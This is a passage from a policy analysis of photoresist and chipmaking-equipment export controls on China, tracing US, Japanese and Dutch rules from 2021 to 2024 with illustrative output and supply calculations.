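Khan also considered whether China might retaliate by withholding raw materials, and noted that after China briefly curbed rare earth exports in 2010, its share of world mine production fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018. This makes Chinese retaliation look less dangerous, but it also counts against a resist ban, which would give Chinese fabs the same reason to find other suppliers. The parallel is imperfect because China still refined nearly all the rare earths mined elsewhere, and making resist is probably closer to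 refining than to mining, since the difficulty lies in the processing.

### Freezing capacity and shrinking it

According to Khan, tool controls would freeze China's advanced capacity or slowly reduce it. Existing machines would wear out sooner if governments also stopped foreign companies from repairing them. Controls on photoresists could make existing fabs lose capacity faster, which is why Khan compares photoresists to ink cartridges.

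This depends heavily on circumstances, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country's fabs process 100,000 wafers a month, every wafer needs an imported resist, and the country plans to double its capacity at an even pace over two years. Without controls, the fabs would average 150,000 wafers a month over the two years, or 3.6 million in total.

Under a tool ban, capacity stays at 100,000 wafers a month and two-year output is 2.4 million. The country falls 1.2 million wafers short of its plan, with three-quarters of the shortfall in the second year. If wear reduced capacity by 5 percent of its original level each year, two-year output would still be about 2.3 million.

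Under a resist ban, the country can install new machines but may have nothing to run through them. Let *s* be its stock of resist, in months of use at the original output, and let *d* be the share of the original output that domestic resist can support. Total output over 24 months is then:

100,000 × (*s* + 24*d*)

The table gives the results in millions of wafers.

| Domestic share | 1 month of stock | 3 months of stock | 6 months of stock |
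|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

With three months of stock and a domestic share of 25 percent, for example, the fabs could run at the original rate for four months, because domestic resist would make the stock last longer. Output would then fall to 25,000 wafers a month. The resist ban does more damage than the tool ban in every case except the one with six months of stock and a domestic share of 75 percent, where the two bans lead to the same total.

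Large stocks of photoresist are hard to keep because it spoils within months, while tools can be stored for far longer. This favours the government imposing a ban on photoresist.

Measuring domestic share by volume can overstate a country's self-sufficiency in resist, because a wafer needs different resists for different layers. A country might make half of its resist, all of it for coarse layers, and still be unable to finish any advanced wafer without imports. The relevant measure is the proportion of wafers for which domestic suppliers can provide every resist.

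That share can also rise during the ban. If it climbed evenly from 10 to 90 percent over the two years, with three months of stock, total output would be 1.5 million wafers, the same as with a constant 50 percent. But the fabs would end the period processing 90,000 wafers a month instead of 50,000, and could soon start to expand. A resist ban therefore does most of its damage early, before substitutes improve, while a tool ban does little at first and more each year, as long as the country can't make the tools itself.

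In the example, adding a tool ban to the resist ban would matter later, when domestic resist became plentiful and the country had no new machines to use it in. It would not reduce any of the totals in the table, because until then there would be too little resist to use the extra machines for long. This supports Khan's advice to add materials controls to tool controls rather than substitute one for the other.

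There was little real-world evidence for the ink-cartridge argument. Khan cited Japan's 2019 curbs as having put Samsung's fabs in jeopardy, but the fabs kept running. The argument rests mainly on the fact that fabs use up resist and can't store it for long.

China also had little advanced capacity for a materials ban to shrink in early 2021. SMIC earned only 1.3 percent of its revenue from 14 nm chips and 6.5 percent from 28 nm chips in the first quarter of 2020. A ban on ArF immersion resist would have mostly hit older production, including chips for ordinary commercial customers, while a tool ban could have kept the advanced lines from growing. The case for controlling resist would become stronger if Chinese fabs bought many machines before the tool controls arrived. Khan saw signs that they were already stockpiling, since China was importing more American chipmaking tools than Taiwan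 was, despite having far less fab capacity.

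## October 2022: the American rules and why tools were easier to police

In 2021, Khan advised controlling tools and materials together. On 7 October 2022, BIS added tools to the American control list but no materials. It did restrict American materials by requiring a licence for anything that exporters knowingly send to an advanced Chinese fab. The requirement did not cover most Japanese materials because they were not subject to the EAR.

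### What the rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. One part covers sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and items for supercomputers. The rest concerns China's ability to make advanced chips itself.

For that purpose BIS created a new list entry, 3B090, for 11 kinds of deposition tool. Most deposit metals such as cobalt and tungsten for a chip's contacts and wiring. Exporters need a licence to send these tools to any buyer in China, and officials apply a presumption of denial. They review applications case by case when the buyer is headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. BIS expected the new entry to add about 50 licence applications a year.

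BIS also wrote an end-use control, section 744.23 of the EAR. Exporters need a licence for any item subject to the EAR if they know that a Chinese fab will use it to develop or produce chips, and the fab makes any of the following:

- logic chips, such as processors, at the 16 or 14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon
- NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage, with 128 layers or more
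- DRAM memory with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nm or less

These thresholds apply to the fab rather than to the item or the chip it helps to make. If a fab makes both old and new chips, the control covers what it buys for both. Officials again presume they will deny a license, with the same exception for foreign-owned fabs.

A third provision restricts what American companies and individuals do, even with goods that are not American. They need a licence to ship such goods to an advanced Chinese fab, help someone else ship them, or service them there. For example, an American engineer needs a licence to repair a Japanese machine in one of these fabs. Congress had given BIS power over Americans' activities mainly in connection with weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS used that power on the grounds that advanced chips could serve weapons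 programmes.

The rule also covers toolmaking in China. As first written, it required a licence for any item subject to the EAR that would help develop or produce chipmaking tools or their parts there. BIS later explained that Chinese-made tools would weaken the controls on fabs. It wrote no equivalent provision to stop China from developing its own resists, gases or slurries, and it confirmed in 2023 that making basic silicon wafers fell outside section 744.23. The rule still affected wafer production indirectly, because the tools it covered included crystal pullers, which grow silicon for wafers. One company that supplied crystal-puller parts to China told BIS it had put all exports on hold.

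### How the end-use control treats materials

The law firm Faegre Drinker warned clients in *BIS Announces New Export Controls on Advance Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) that the rule could affect even "EAR99" goods, which are subject to the EAR but appear on no control list. Many ordinary industrial products fall into this category. An American maker of polishing slurry, for example, now needs a licence to supply an advanced Chinese fab.

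Exporters often don't know which chips a fab makes. In that case they need a licence only for items in category 3 of the control list that fall in product groups B (equipment), C (materials), D (software) or E (technology). American ArF and KrF resists need a licence because they are in group C, under the weaker entry 3C992, but unlisted wafers and slurries don't.

The table shows how American law treats different materials when the Chinese buyer is not on the Entity List and no other restriction applies.

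| Material | Fab makes advanced chips | Exporter doesn't know the node | Fab makes only older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| American EUV resist | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| American ArF or KrF resist | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| American silicon wafers and slurries on no list | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Japanese resist not subject to the EAR | No licence | No licence | No licence |

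BIS classifies photomasks as equipment, so listed masks fall under group B. Sending a listed American mask to an advanced fab, or to one whose node is unknown, requires a licence.

Exporters can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask questions. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the tool controls and answered public comments, warns that deliberate ignorance is itself a violation. A buyer's written promise helps, but the exporter must also weigh anything else it learns in the normal course of business.

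The February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, still contained the two provisions for fabs. By then they also applied to Macau and other destinations under American arms embargoes, and they excluded certain fabs that BIS controlled through the Entity List instead.

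### The reasons officials gave

*Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, connects the rule with a speech that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, gave on 16 September 2022. American policy had been to keep China a few generations behind, but Sullivan said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In the rule itself, BIS gave military and human rights reasons, saying that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make the necessary chips.

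According to CSIS, the rule also differed from earlier policy in trying to degrade China's existing chipmaking capacity. Khan had argued that controls on photoresist could do this.

BIS did not explain why the new list entry covered only tools, either in the rule's preamble or in its 2023 answers to comments, which cover 63 topics. But the answers show how BIS decided what to control, and two of its tests count against listing most materials.

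One test was whether an item is specific to advanced chips. BIS wrote that, with limited exceptions, the tools it added to the list in 2023 were used only to make such chips. It also dropped one of the 11 entries from 2022, which covered a tool that deposits thin cobalt films, after a commenter pointed out that fabs had long used such tools at nodes like 65 nm. ArF immersion resist would fail the same test, and many gases and wet chemicals are even less specific to advanced chips.

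Immersion scanners also serve a wide range of nodes, but in 2023 BIS listed some of them by setting a limit based on overlay, which measures how accurately a scanner lines up one exposure with another. A similar limit for resist would be harder to find. When a fab without EUV tools makes 7 nm chips by multiple patterning, the result depends heavily on overlay, but the resist used for each exposure may not have to print much finer lines than it would in an older chip.

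The other test was whether buyers could get the item elsewhere. Several commenters objected that the provision on toolmaking covered even unlisted goods. They warned that American suppliers would lose long-held positions to foreign competitors, including Chinese producers of raw materials. One feared that even if BIS granted licences, the company would lose its advantage in delivery times while it waited for them. BIS agreed to limit the provision to listed items because unlisted ones were available "from multiple sources". This is the closest BIS came to explaining why it spared materials, but the change applied only to goods for making tools. Unlisted American materials still needed a licence if they were going to an advanced fab.

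BIS also took masks out of the toolmaking provision in 2023, so that provision no longer required exporters to get a licence to supply Chinese mask makers. Khan, by contrast, had recommended a joint control on masks and the machines that write them. By February 2025 BIS had brought the production of EUV mask blanks back under the provision.

Trade associations did not argue that materials were less sensitive than tools. In an earlier BIS consultation on "foundational" technologies, SEMI argued that most technology for both chipmaking equipment and materials should not face new controls. After the October 2023 revision, it warned of "the risks of unilateral and broad controls", according to EP&T Magazine (2023). SEMI's members sell both tools and materials, so it had little reason to favour one over the other.

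Concern about the supply of older chips may have mattered too. CSIS cited an estimate that China made 15 percent of the world's chips at 28 nm and above, and that its share would reach 40 percent by 2025. Cutting off the Chinese fabs that made these chips would have worsened shortages when inflation was at its highest in decades. A general ban on ArF resist would have carried that risk, which the end-use control mostly avoided.

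Because of the end-use control, BIS also had little to gain from moving American ArF resist to the strict list. Suppliers already needed a licence to sell to advanced fabs and to fabs whose node they didn't know. Listing the resist would have extended that requirement only to fabs known to make older chips, which BIS said it was trying not to disturb. It would not have closed the larger gap, which was in Japanese materials.

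### How far American law reaches

American firms dominate chip design software and several important kinds of chipmaking tool, as CSIS notes, so BIS could do a great deal of damage to China's chipmakers without help from other governments. It had much less power over materials, because Japanese firms lead in several of them. If it had banned only American photoresist, Japanese suppliers would probably have picked up most of the lost sales.

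The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), whose members account for more than 99 percent of American chip industry revenue, made a similar argument about the whole rule. It warned that the controls would become "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless allies soon adopted them, because foreign firms could sell China what American firms could not and spend the profits on research. It thought buyers could replace some American products overnight but would need many years to replace others.

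BIS can extend its authority to foreign goods in two main ways, and both suit tools better than chemicals. One is the de minimis rule, which depends on how much controlled American content a product contains. A lithography machine contains thousands of parts, some of them American. In 2023 BIS removed the usual 25 percent allowance for immersion scanners whose overlay is between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, with one exception.

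Japanese resist is much harder to control in this way. Ordinary solvents are not on any control list, so even American ones would probably not count as controlled content.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made. In October 2022 BIS wrote new versions for advanced chips, for supercomputers and for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. None of them applied to foreign tools for advanced fabs in general, so BIS gained no new authority over Japanese toolmakers either. Legal reach can explain why Washington started with American tools, but it can't by itself explain why controls on Japanese tools came before controls on Japanese resist, because the United States needed Tokyo's help with both.

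BIS could have written a version for Japanese materials by applying the wording it used for the 28 organisations to advanced fabs. That wording can cover any foreign product, not only machines, used to make components that those organisations order, including chips, if the product meets the test for American technology.

Many resist plants might not have met the test, however, because the American technology it refers to is for electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. Toolmakers depend on such technology, and their machines are full of electronics, but a resist plant mostly mixes and purifies chemicals. It might meet the test because of an inspection machine used to test its products, but the owner could try to replace that machine with one from elsewhere. There were by then nine kinds of foreign direct product rule, and the Semiconductor Industry Association reported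 that foreign firms, unsure of the limits, were already avoiding American parts even where the rules did not apply.

American law can also restrict Japanese resist through its ingredients, though more narrowly. When asked how far up the supply chain the end-use control goes, BIS said it depends on what the exporter knows. An American chemical company needs a licence if it knows that a Japanese customer will turn its product into resist for an advanced Chinese fab. The Japanese resist maker can avoid the restriction if it can buy the ingredient from someone else.

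The restriction on Americans at first gave the United States another way to control sales of foreign materials. An American who arranged a sale of Japanese resist to an advanced Chinese fab needed a licence, even though the resist was not subject to the EAR. In 2023 BIS gave up most of this control by exempting Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries.

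Japan, by contrast, had direct authority over its materials firms. The Semiconductor Industry Association listed provisions in Japanese and Dutch law that allow those governments to require licences for unlisted goods because of their end use. Governments had begun to create such powers in the early 1990s to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. One commenter told BIS that no ally had yet informed its citizens that helping China to make advanced chips could count as support for such weapons. In 2019, METI had also quickly tightened licensing for materials already on its list.

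### Why tools are easier to police

One commenter doubted that American officials could keep track of chipmaking tools after delivery to China, because fabs might resell whole production lines to companies that make military products. BIS conceded that transfers inside China were a concern, but pointed out that toolmakers usually have staff on site to help run their machines and that some licences require an import certificate from the Chinese government.

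Lithography machines are also easier to police because toolmakers sell so few of them that officials can consider every sale. A maker that services a machine knows where it is and can withhold parts and repairs if the buyer moves it to a forbidden fab. These safeguards are weaker for simple or second-hand machines, which a fab may be able to maintain without the maker's help.

Materials suppliers often know much less about their final customers. One commenter told BIS that many layers of purchasing might separate a supplier of materials or components from the fab that uses them. Distributors have the same problem, because they may sell one product to dozens of fabs. BIS said that if a distributor of listed chipmaking items knows its products go into Chinese chipmaking but can't tell which ones go to advanced fabs, it needs a licence for all of them, except any it can show are not for making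 chips in China.

Buyers can also send materials on to places the exporting government did not intend, as Korean companies did when they sent some Japanese hydrogen fluoride to their factories in China.

### How much resist an advanced fab needs

The quantities of resist are small enough to hide. A fab's monthly use is roughly:

wafers per month × ArF layers per wafer × resist per layer

A large fab can process 50,000 wafers a month. Assume, for illustration, that it coats each wafer 30 times with ArF resist and uses 2 millilitres per coat. It would then need 3,000 litres of resist a month, or three cubic metres. Even with twice as many coats and twice as much resist in each, a month's supply would be 12 cubic metres, which would fit in one ordinary shipping container.

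A smuggler would not need a separate shipment if older Chinese fabs could still buy the same resist legally. Suppose those fabs process 200,000 wafers a month, with ten ArF coats each and 2 millilitres a coat. They would use 4,000 litres a month. Supplying the large advanced fab as well would raise their orders by 75 percent, which their suppliers would probably notice. But a small advanced line of 5,000 wafers a month would need only 300 litres. The older fabs could cover that by ordering 7.5 percent more, which could pass for normal growth.

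### Why resist may be easier to police than other materials

A few Japanese companies make much of the world's advanced resist, which makes the small volume less of an obstacle. Officials would have to watch those companies, not thousands of chemical companies. METI did this on a small scale when it licensed exports of EUV resist to South Korea in 2019. However, those buyers were large Korean companies with nothing to gain from hiding what they made, while Chinese buyers under a ban would have a strong reason to hide it.

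Resist is also hard to divert because suppliers tailor it to each customer, so one fab's resist might work poorly in another. Tailoring is less of an obstacle when one company runs both old and new fabs, since it could order resist for the old fab and adapt the new fab's process to it.

Because resist spoils within months, smugglers would also have to keep delivering it, and each order would give the supplier and the authorities another chance to compare it with the buyer's declared capacity. A fab that obtains a forbidden machine and can maintain it may use it for decades, while a forbidden batch of resist helps for a few months at most. A control on resist could therefore do considerable harm even if smugglers occasionally got a shipment through.

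A licence would not have to delay every delivery, either. BIS told the supplier worried about waiting times that companies can apply before they have a purchase order and that licences generally last four years. A materials firm could get one licence for a fab that makes older chips and then ship to it as usual. In 2022 BIS expected only about 25 extra applications a year under the end-use provisions for fabs and toolmaking, although those provisions covered a very wide range of goods.

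BIS applied the end-use control to American materials even though they were hard to trace. When a commenter complained about the many layers of purchasing, BIS accepted that the control "may present a compliance challenge" but kept it. It expected that Chinese companies that were open about their capabilities would be less affected. Enforcement problems may still have influenced its choices in private.

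The enforcement argument is strongest for common gases and acids, which many companies make and nearly every fab uses. It is much weaker for resist, and weakest for photomasks, because a company that makes masks for an outside customer can see from the design roughly how advanced the chip is.

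## 2023: the Japanese and Dutch tool lists and the photoresist gap

The American rules of October 2022 left Japanese and Dutch toolmakers largely free to sell to advanced Chinese fabs. In late January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict those sales, but the three governments published no terms. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because some details were still unsettled.

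CSIS inferred from existing U.S. rules that the United States wanted to keep advanced Dutch and Japanese lithography machines out of China and to stop companies in both countries from developing substitutes for the American tools China could no longer buy. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace those tools alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

Photoresist was different because Japanese companies already made most of it, so there was little American business for them to take over. Controlling it would have meant asking Japan to give up an existing trade. But the same was true of immersion scanners, which no American company makes, so this alone can't explain why the governments treated the two differently.

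At first, outsiders did not know whether the understanding covered materials. CSIS thought it might if the materials were "genuine market chokepoints". Che's *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China* listed high-end photoresist among the open questions. The Japanese and Dutch governments answered that question when they published their lists.

### The Japanese list

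METI's order, *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023), added 23 items to Japan's control list. METI released a draft on 31 March 2023, issued the final order on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July. The table groups the items by process step, using the count in Baker McKenzie's *Japan announces amendment of export control regulations on additional semiconductor-related items* (2023).

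| Process step | Items | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove residues, oxides and contaminants from the wafer |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down films of metals, insulators or silicon, including one that coats EUV masks |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines that use heat to close gaps in metal films |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners, machines that coat and develop EUV resist, EUV pellicles, and machines that make the pellicles |
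| Etching | 3 | Machines for three-dimensional transistors and for deep, narrow holes |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks and mask blanks |

The only consumable among the 23 items is the EUV pellicle, a thin film that keeps dust off a photomask during exposure. Fabs have to replace pellicles because EUV light wears them out. Listing them can't have cost Japanese suppliers much business in China, because fabs there had no EUV machines.

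The item for EUV resist covers the machines that coat, bake and develop it. The resist itself was already on Japan's list. The inspection item also covers only machines, although *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023), an English summary from the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, translates it as if it covered mask blanks too.

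The item for scanners calculates feature size with a k₁ of 0.25, as the current American entry does. Its 45 nm limit covers immersion scanners but not dry ones, because even the best dry ArF scanners only reach about 52 nm. METI set no overlay limit, so the order covered even old immersion scanners until September 2024, when METI revised the thresholds for seven of the 23 items, as its *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) explains. Japan did not control the ArF immersion resist that these scanners expose.

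METI could probably have listed the resist as easily as the machines. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that the ministry needed no new law or cabinet order for the machines, because Japan's export control order already had a heading for chipmaking equipment. It only had to change the specifications under that heading. The control list also covered some photoresists but stopped just short of ArF, so extending the entry to 193 nm would have been a similar change. A lack of legal authority therefore explains little of Japan's choice.

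The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan was acting to prevent military use of advanced chips and had taken account of other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. The American controls gave Japan a model for listing tools, but not for listing ArF resist. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft amendment, calculates that one of Japan's 11 deposition items covered over 95 percent of the tools in the American entry 3B090, and the other ten went beyond that entry. Japan was willing to go further than the United States on tools, but it left its resist entry unchanged.

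The order applies to every destination. Exporters can use bulk licences for 42 countries and territories, but they generally need an individual licence for each export to about 160 others, including China. Nakagawa and colleagues note that METI can also grant a special bulk licence for sales to an established customer in China. Nishimura said the measure was not an embargo and that METI could approve exports with no risk of military use. About ten Japanese companies made the listed equipment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023). Nishimura expected the effect on them to be limited.

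Japan has less control than the United States over goods after export. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* notes that Japanese law does not regulate re-exports. METI can ask an exporter to report them, but cannot punish one that breaks the agreement. This would be more of a problem for resist than for scanners, which are harder to move unnoticed. But METI accepted the same weakness when it listed pellicles, which are also small and easy to ship.

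### The Dutch list

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the Dutch controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. The government published them on 30 June in its official gazette, as Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and they took effect on 1 September. Exporters need a licence to send the following items outside the European Union:

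- EUV pellicles
- machines that make EUV pellicles
- EUV scanners not already on the EU list, and immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less
- atomic-layer deposition machines for the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage
- machines that grow crystal layers of silicon or silicon-germanium
- machines that fill very narrow gaps between metal wires with insulator
- software and technology for any of these items

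The pellicle is again the only consumable. The overlay limit made the Dutch control on scanners narrower than the Japanese one. ASML needed Dutch licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion models, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*, but could still sell the older NXT:1980i series without a licence. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had used the 1980i to start mass production at 7 nm. In October 2023, BIS introduced an overlay limit to control immersion scanners that the Dutch rule had missed.

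The Dutch government had little to decide about chemicals. In the letter, which parliament published as Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), Schreinemacher said the controls covered technologies in which the Netherlands had a "unique and leading position", such as immersion lithography and deposition. The country has no comparable position in photoresist, and Khan had not counted it among the partners needed for a resist control. The European plant that had supplied Samsung with EUV resist in 2019 was in Belgium, outside Dutch licensing. The Dutch government expected only about 20 licence applications a year after an initial 24, because very few Dutch companies made the listed goods.

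All six kinds of goods on the Dutch list also appear on the Japanese list, often with the same numerical limits, although Nishimura denied coordinating with the United States. For example, both lists cover machines that grow crystal layers at 685°C or below and machines that fill gaps less than 25 nm wide. Japan and the Netherlands probably worked from a shared draft that included pellicles but not ArF resist. If so, they and the United States had settled on tools before METI wrote its order, but the lists don't show which government left resist out or whether any of them had proposed including it.

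Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target of its controls. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* attributes this to a wish to make Chinese retaliation less likely. China's ambassador to the Netherlands still warned that "China won't just swallow this", and Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of rare-earth processing technology. Both governments controlled tools despite these threats. The threats may have discouraged them from adding materials, but the 2023 documents contain no direct evidence of that.

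### SemiAnalysis's case for controlling resist

Before either list appeared, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued that foreign governments should also stop shipments of photoresist to China. Its paper *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, published on 29 January 2023, argued that a ban on new deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines would leave the ones China already owned running. DUV covers KrF, ArF and ArF immersion lithography. Chinese fabs could move these machines from older chips to advanced ones, and foreign governments could not see which node each machine served. All of the machines need photoresist, and a handful of Japanese companies supply most of it.

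SemiAnalysis also calculated how far a fab could push older machines with self-aligned quadruple patterning, a technique that uses deposition and etching to turn each printed line into four. The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. To get lines at a pitch *p*, the fab only has to print them at 4*p*. The feature size in the Rayleigh formula is half the printed pitch, or 2*p*, so:

k₁ = 2*p* × NA / λ

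A single exposure can't work if k₁ is below 0.25, and a higher value makes printing easier. The table gives SemiAnalysis's results for the closest-spaced metal wires at three nodes.

| Node | Metal pitch | Machine | k₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 28 nm | ArF immersion (NA 1.35) | 0.39 |
| 7 nm | 40 nm | Dry ArF (NA 0.93) | 0.39 |
| 16 nm | 64 nm | Best KrF (NA 0.93) | 0.48 |
| 16 nm | 64 nm | Mid-range KrF (NA 0.80) | 0.41 |

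All four values are well above the limit. By this reasoning, a government that wanted to stop China from making 16 nm chips would have to control KrF resist and some KrF machines, as well as ArF resist and machines. That would affect an even larger number of ordinary chips than a ban on ArF resist would.

The calculation covers only the spacing of the lines. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that overlay was also critical but did not work out which older machines were accurate enough. CSIS accepted that multiple patterning on older machines might work in theory, but doubted that a fab relying on them could make advanced chips in competitive quantity, quality and price.

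### The estimate of 100,000 wafers a month

SemiAnalysis claimed that SMIC had more than a hundred DUV tools and could make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm if it reassigned them to that work. This potential output would have exceeded the combined capacity of Samsung and Intel at 7 nm and below.

A later article from the same firm makes it possible to check the assumptions. In September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that SMIC's first 7 nm fab could reach 30,000 wafers a month without taking machines from other fabs. They had heard that the fab would have 15 immersion scanners by mid-2024. They assumed that each wafer needed 60 exposures and that each scanner could perform about 165 an hour. If the scanners ran without a break for a 30-day month, output would be:

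15 × 165 × 720 / 60 ≈ 29,700 wafers

At that rate, 100,000 wafers a month would take about 50 scanners. Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC had "well over 30" advanced ASML immersion scanners for all its nodes. The January estimate therefore depended on using older DUV machines for many of the layers, or on running the scanners much faster. Either was possible, since only about 40 of the 60 layers were critical and ASML advertised 330 exposures an hour for its newest model in the series.

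SMIC would also have had to give up much of its production of older chips, which earned most of its revenue in 2020. Quadruple patterning adds many steps besides lithography, so SMIC would have needed enough etch, deposition and inspection tools for those steps too. The estimate is therefore best treated as an upper limit. Even 30,000 wafers a month would be a substantial supply of advanced chips that a ban on new tools would not affect, so the case for resist controls doesn't depend on the estimate.

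### What SemiAnalysis got wrong, and a problem with its remedy

The gap in photoresist controls was Japanese resist for DUV machines, which made up most of what Chinese fabs used. EUV resist had long been on the Japanese and American control lists. American suppliers had needed a licence to sell any resist to SMIC since December 2020, and to any advanced Chinese fab since October 2022. SemiAnalysis was therefore wrong to describe a "complete lack of restrictions around photoresists".

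SemiAnalysis's own argument also complicates the proposed remedy. If governments can't tell which node a scanner serves, they can't easily tell which node its resist serves either. A control limited to advanced fabs would then miss some of the production it was meant to stop. A ban on all DUV resist would avoid this problem but also halt Chinese production of chips for cars, appliances and other ordinary goods.

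Resist suppliers may know more than governments about which node a customer is making, because they often tailor the resist to it. METI could have required suppliers to report the node when they applied for licences. This requirement might have caught a fab that switched its scanners to 7 nm and ordered a new formula, but not one that kept using a resist it already bought for older chips.

### The Mate 60 Pro

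In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without disclosing the origin of its advanced processor. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made the processor with its second-generation 7 nm process. SMIC had used multiple patterning instead of EUV (James, *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*). Analysts already knew that SMIC could make 7 nm chips, but according to TRT World's *Chip wars*, few had expected it to make them on a commercial scale for a phone.

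The phone changed the argument about materials. When Khan proposed resist controls in 2021, China had little advanced production for them to disrupt. By 2023, SMIC had a working 7 nm line that might shut down if its supply of resist or other chemicals were cut off. Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could yield more than 10 million chips a year the size of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, even if half were faulty. That assumes SMIC used the whole line for AI chips and could get the memory and packaging they needed.

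Patel and colleagues declared that the American controls had failed. They listed 20 further measures governments could take, including limits on ArF immersion resist, photomasks, mask blanks, etching gases and deposition precursors. They did not advocate any particular measure, whereas SemiAnalysis had said in January that resist shipments "must also be stopped".

The phone was weaker evidence about the Japanese and Dutch controls. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, too late to affect the tools that made the phone's processor. Patel and colleagues also alleged that SMIC had bought tools for its 28 nm lines and used them at 7 nm. If so, officials could have responded by enforcing the existing tool controls better, without adding controls on materials. Tsui (2023) reported in *Have US sanctions failed to hurt China's chip production?* that experts disagreed over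 whether the controls had failed.

### The letters to SMIC's American suppliers

The American government restricted materials too, but only those from American suppliers. In late 2023 the Commerce Department sent these suppliers dozens of letters suspending permission to sell to SMIC South, SMIC's most advanced plant. Alper and Freifeld (2024) revealed the letters in February 2024 in *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. Experts told Alper and Freifeld that only this plant could have made the phone's processor.

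Many American companies had already stopped supplying SMIC South, but Entegris, a Massachusetts company that makes filters, gases, chemicals and wafer-handling products, was still doing so. China accounted for 16 percent of Entegris's sales in 2023. According to one of Alper and Freifeld's sources, the letters stopped shipments of materials and parts worth millions of dollars. Entegris said it had a valid licence and halted the shipments when the letters arrived, and Alper and Freifeld found no evidence that it had broken any rules.

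The October 2022 rules were aimed at the plant, but Entegris could supply it with American materials for over a year afterwards because the rules did not cancel existing licences. BIS applied its presumption of denial only to new applications. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the delay "negligent work".

Listing filters or cleaning chemicals would affect sales to hundreds of fabs that make ordinary chips, but a government can use a letter to stop sales of both listed and unlisted goods to a single plant. Suppliers then know that the plant is off limits and no longer have to work out which chips it makes. This avoids the problem that SemiAnalysis identified, provided that the government knows which plant to name.

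Letters are also quick and can stay private. The SMIC letters suspended permissions that suppliers already held, but the Commerce Department can use "is-informed" letters to impose new licence requirements on the companies that receive them. These letters let the department avoid lengthy rulemaking, according to Harici's *US orders chip equipment makers to halt shipments to China's Hua Hong*, which reports their later use against the chipmaker Hua Hong. In 2022 the department sent them to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips, and to the toolmakers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA about advanced Chinese plants. It later turned those restrictions into general rules.

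The SMIC letters could not stop foreign companies from selling materials outside American jurisdiction. Lita Shon-Roy, chief executive of the market research firm Techcet, told Alper and Freifeld that SMIC South could probably get most of the chemicals and parts it needed from China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. A sudden loss of American supplies might still interrupt production for three to nine months, depending on stocks, while the plant found and tested replacements. But SMIC had reason to prepare, because it had been on the Entity List for three years and many American suppliers had already left.

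The letters had even less effect on photoresist sales, because most photoresist came from Japanese companies, which could generally still sell ArF immersion resist to SMIC South. The United States needed Japan's help to stop those sales and asked for it in 2024.

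## 2024: Washington asks for photoresist limits and Tokyo holds back

In early 2024 the United States asked Japan for the limits that METI had left out of its 2023 list. American officials wanted Japanese companies to restrict sales to China of specialised chipmaking chemicals, including photoresist, according to the South China Morning Post's *US calls for Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan to tighten chip curbs*. Commerce Department officials raised tighter controls at a meeting in Tokyo in February. The Japanese government responded coolly, saying it wanted to assess the effect of its existing controls before considering more.

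Public knowledge of the request comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Rajan relayed Bloomberg's story for Reuters in *US urges allies to tighten China's access to chip technology, Bloomberg reports*, but got no immediate comment from METI or the Commerce Department. The story leaves out whether Washington wanted to stop resist sales to every Chinese fab or only to advanced ones.

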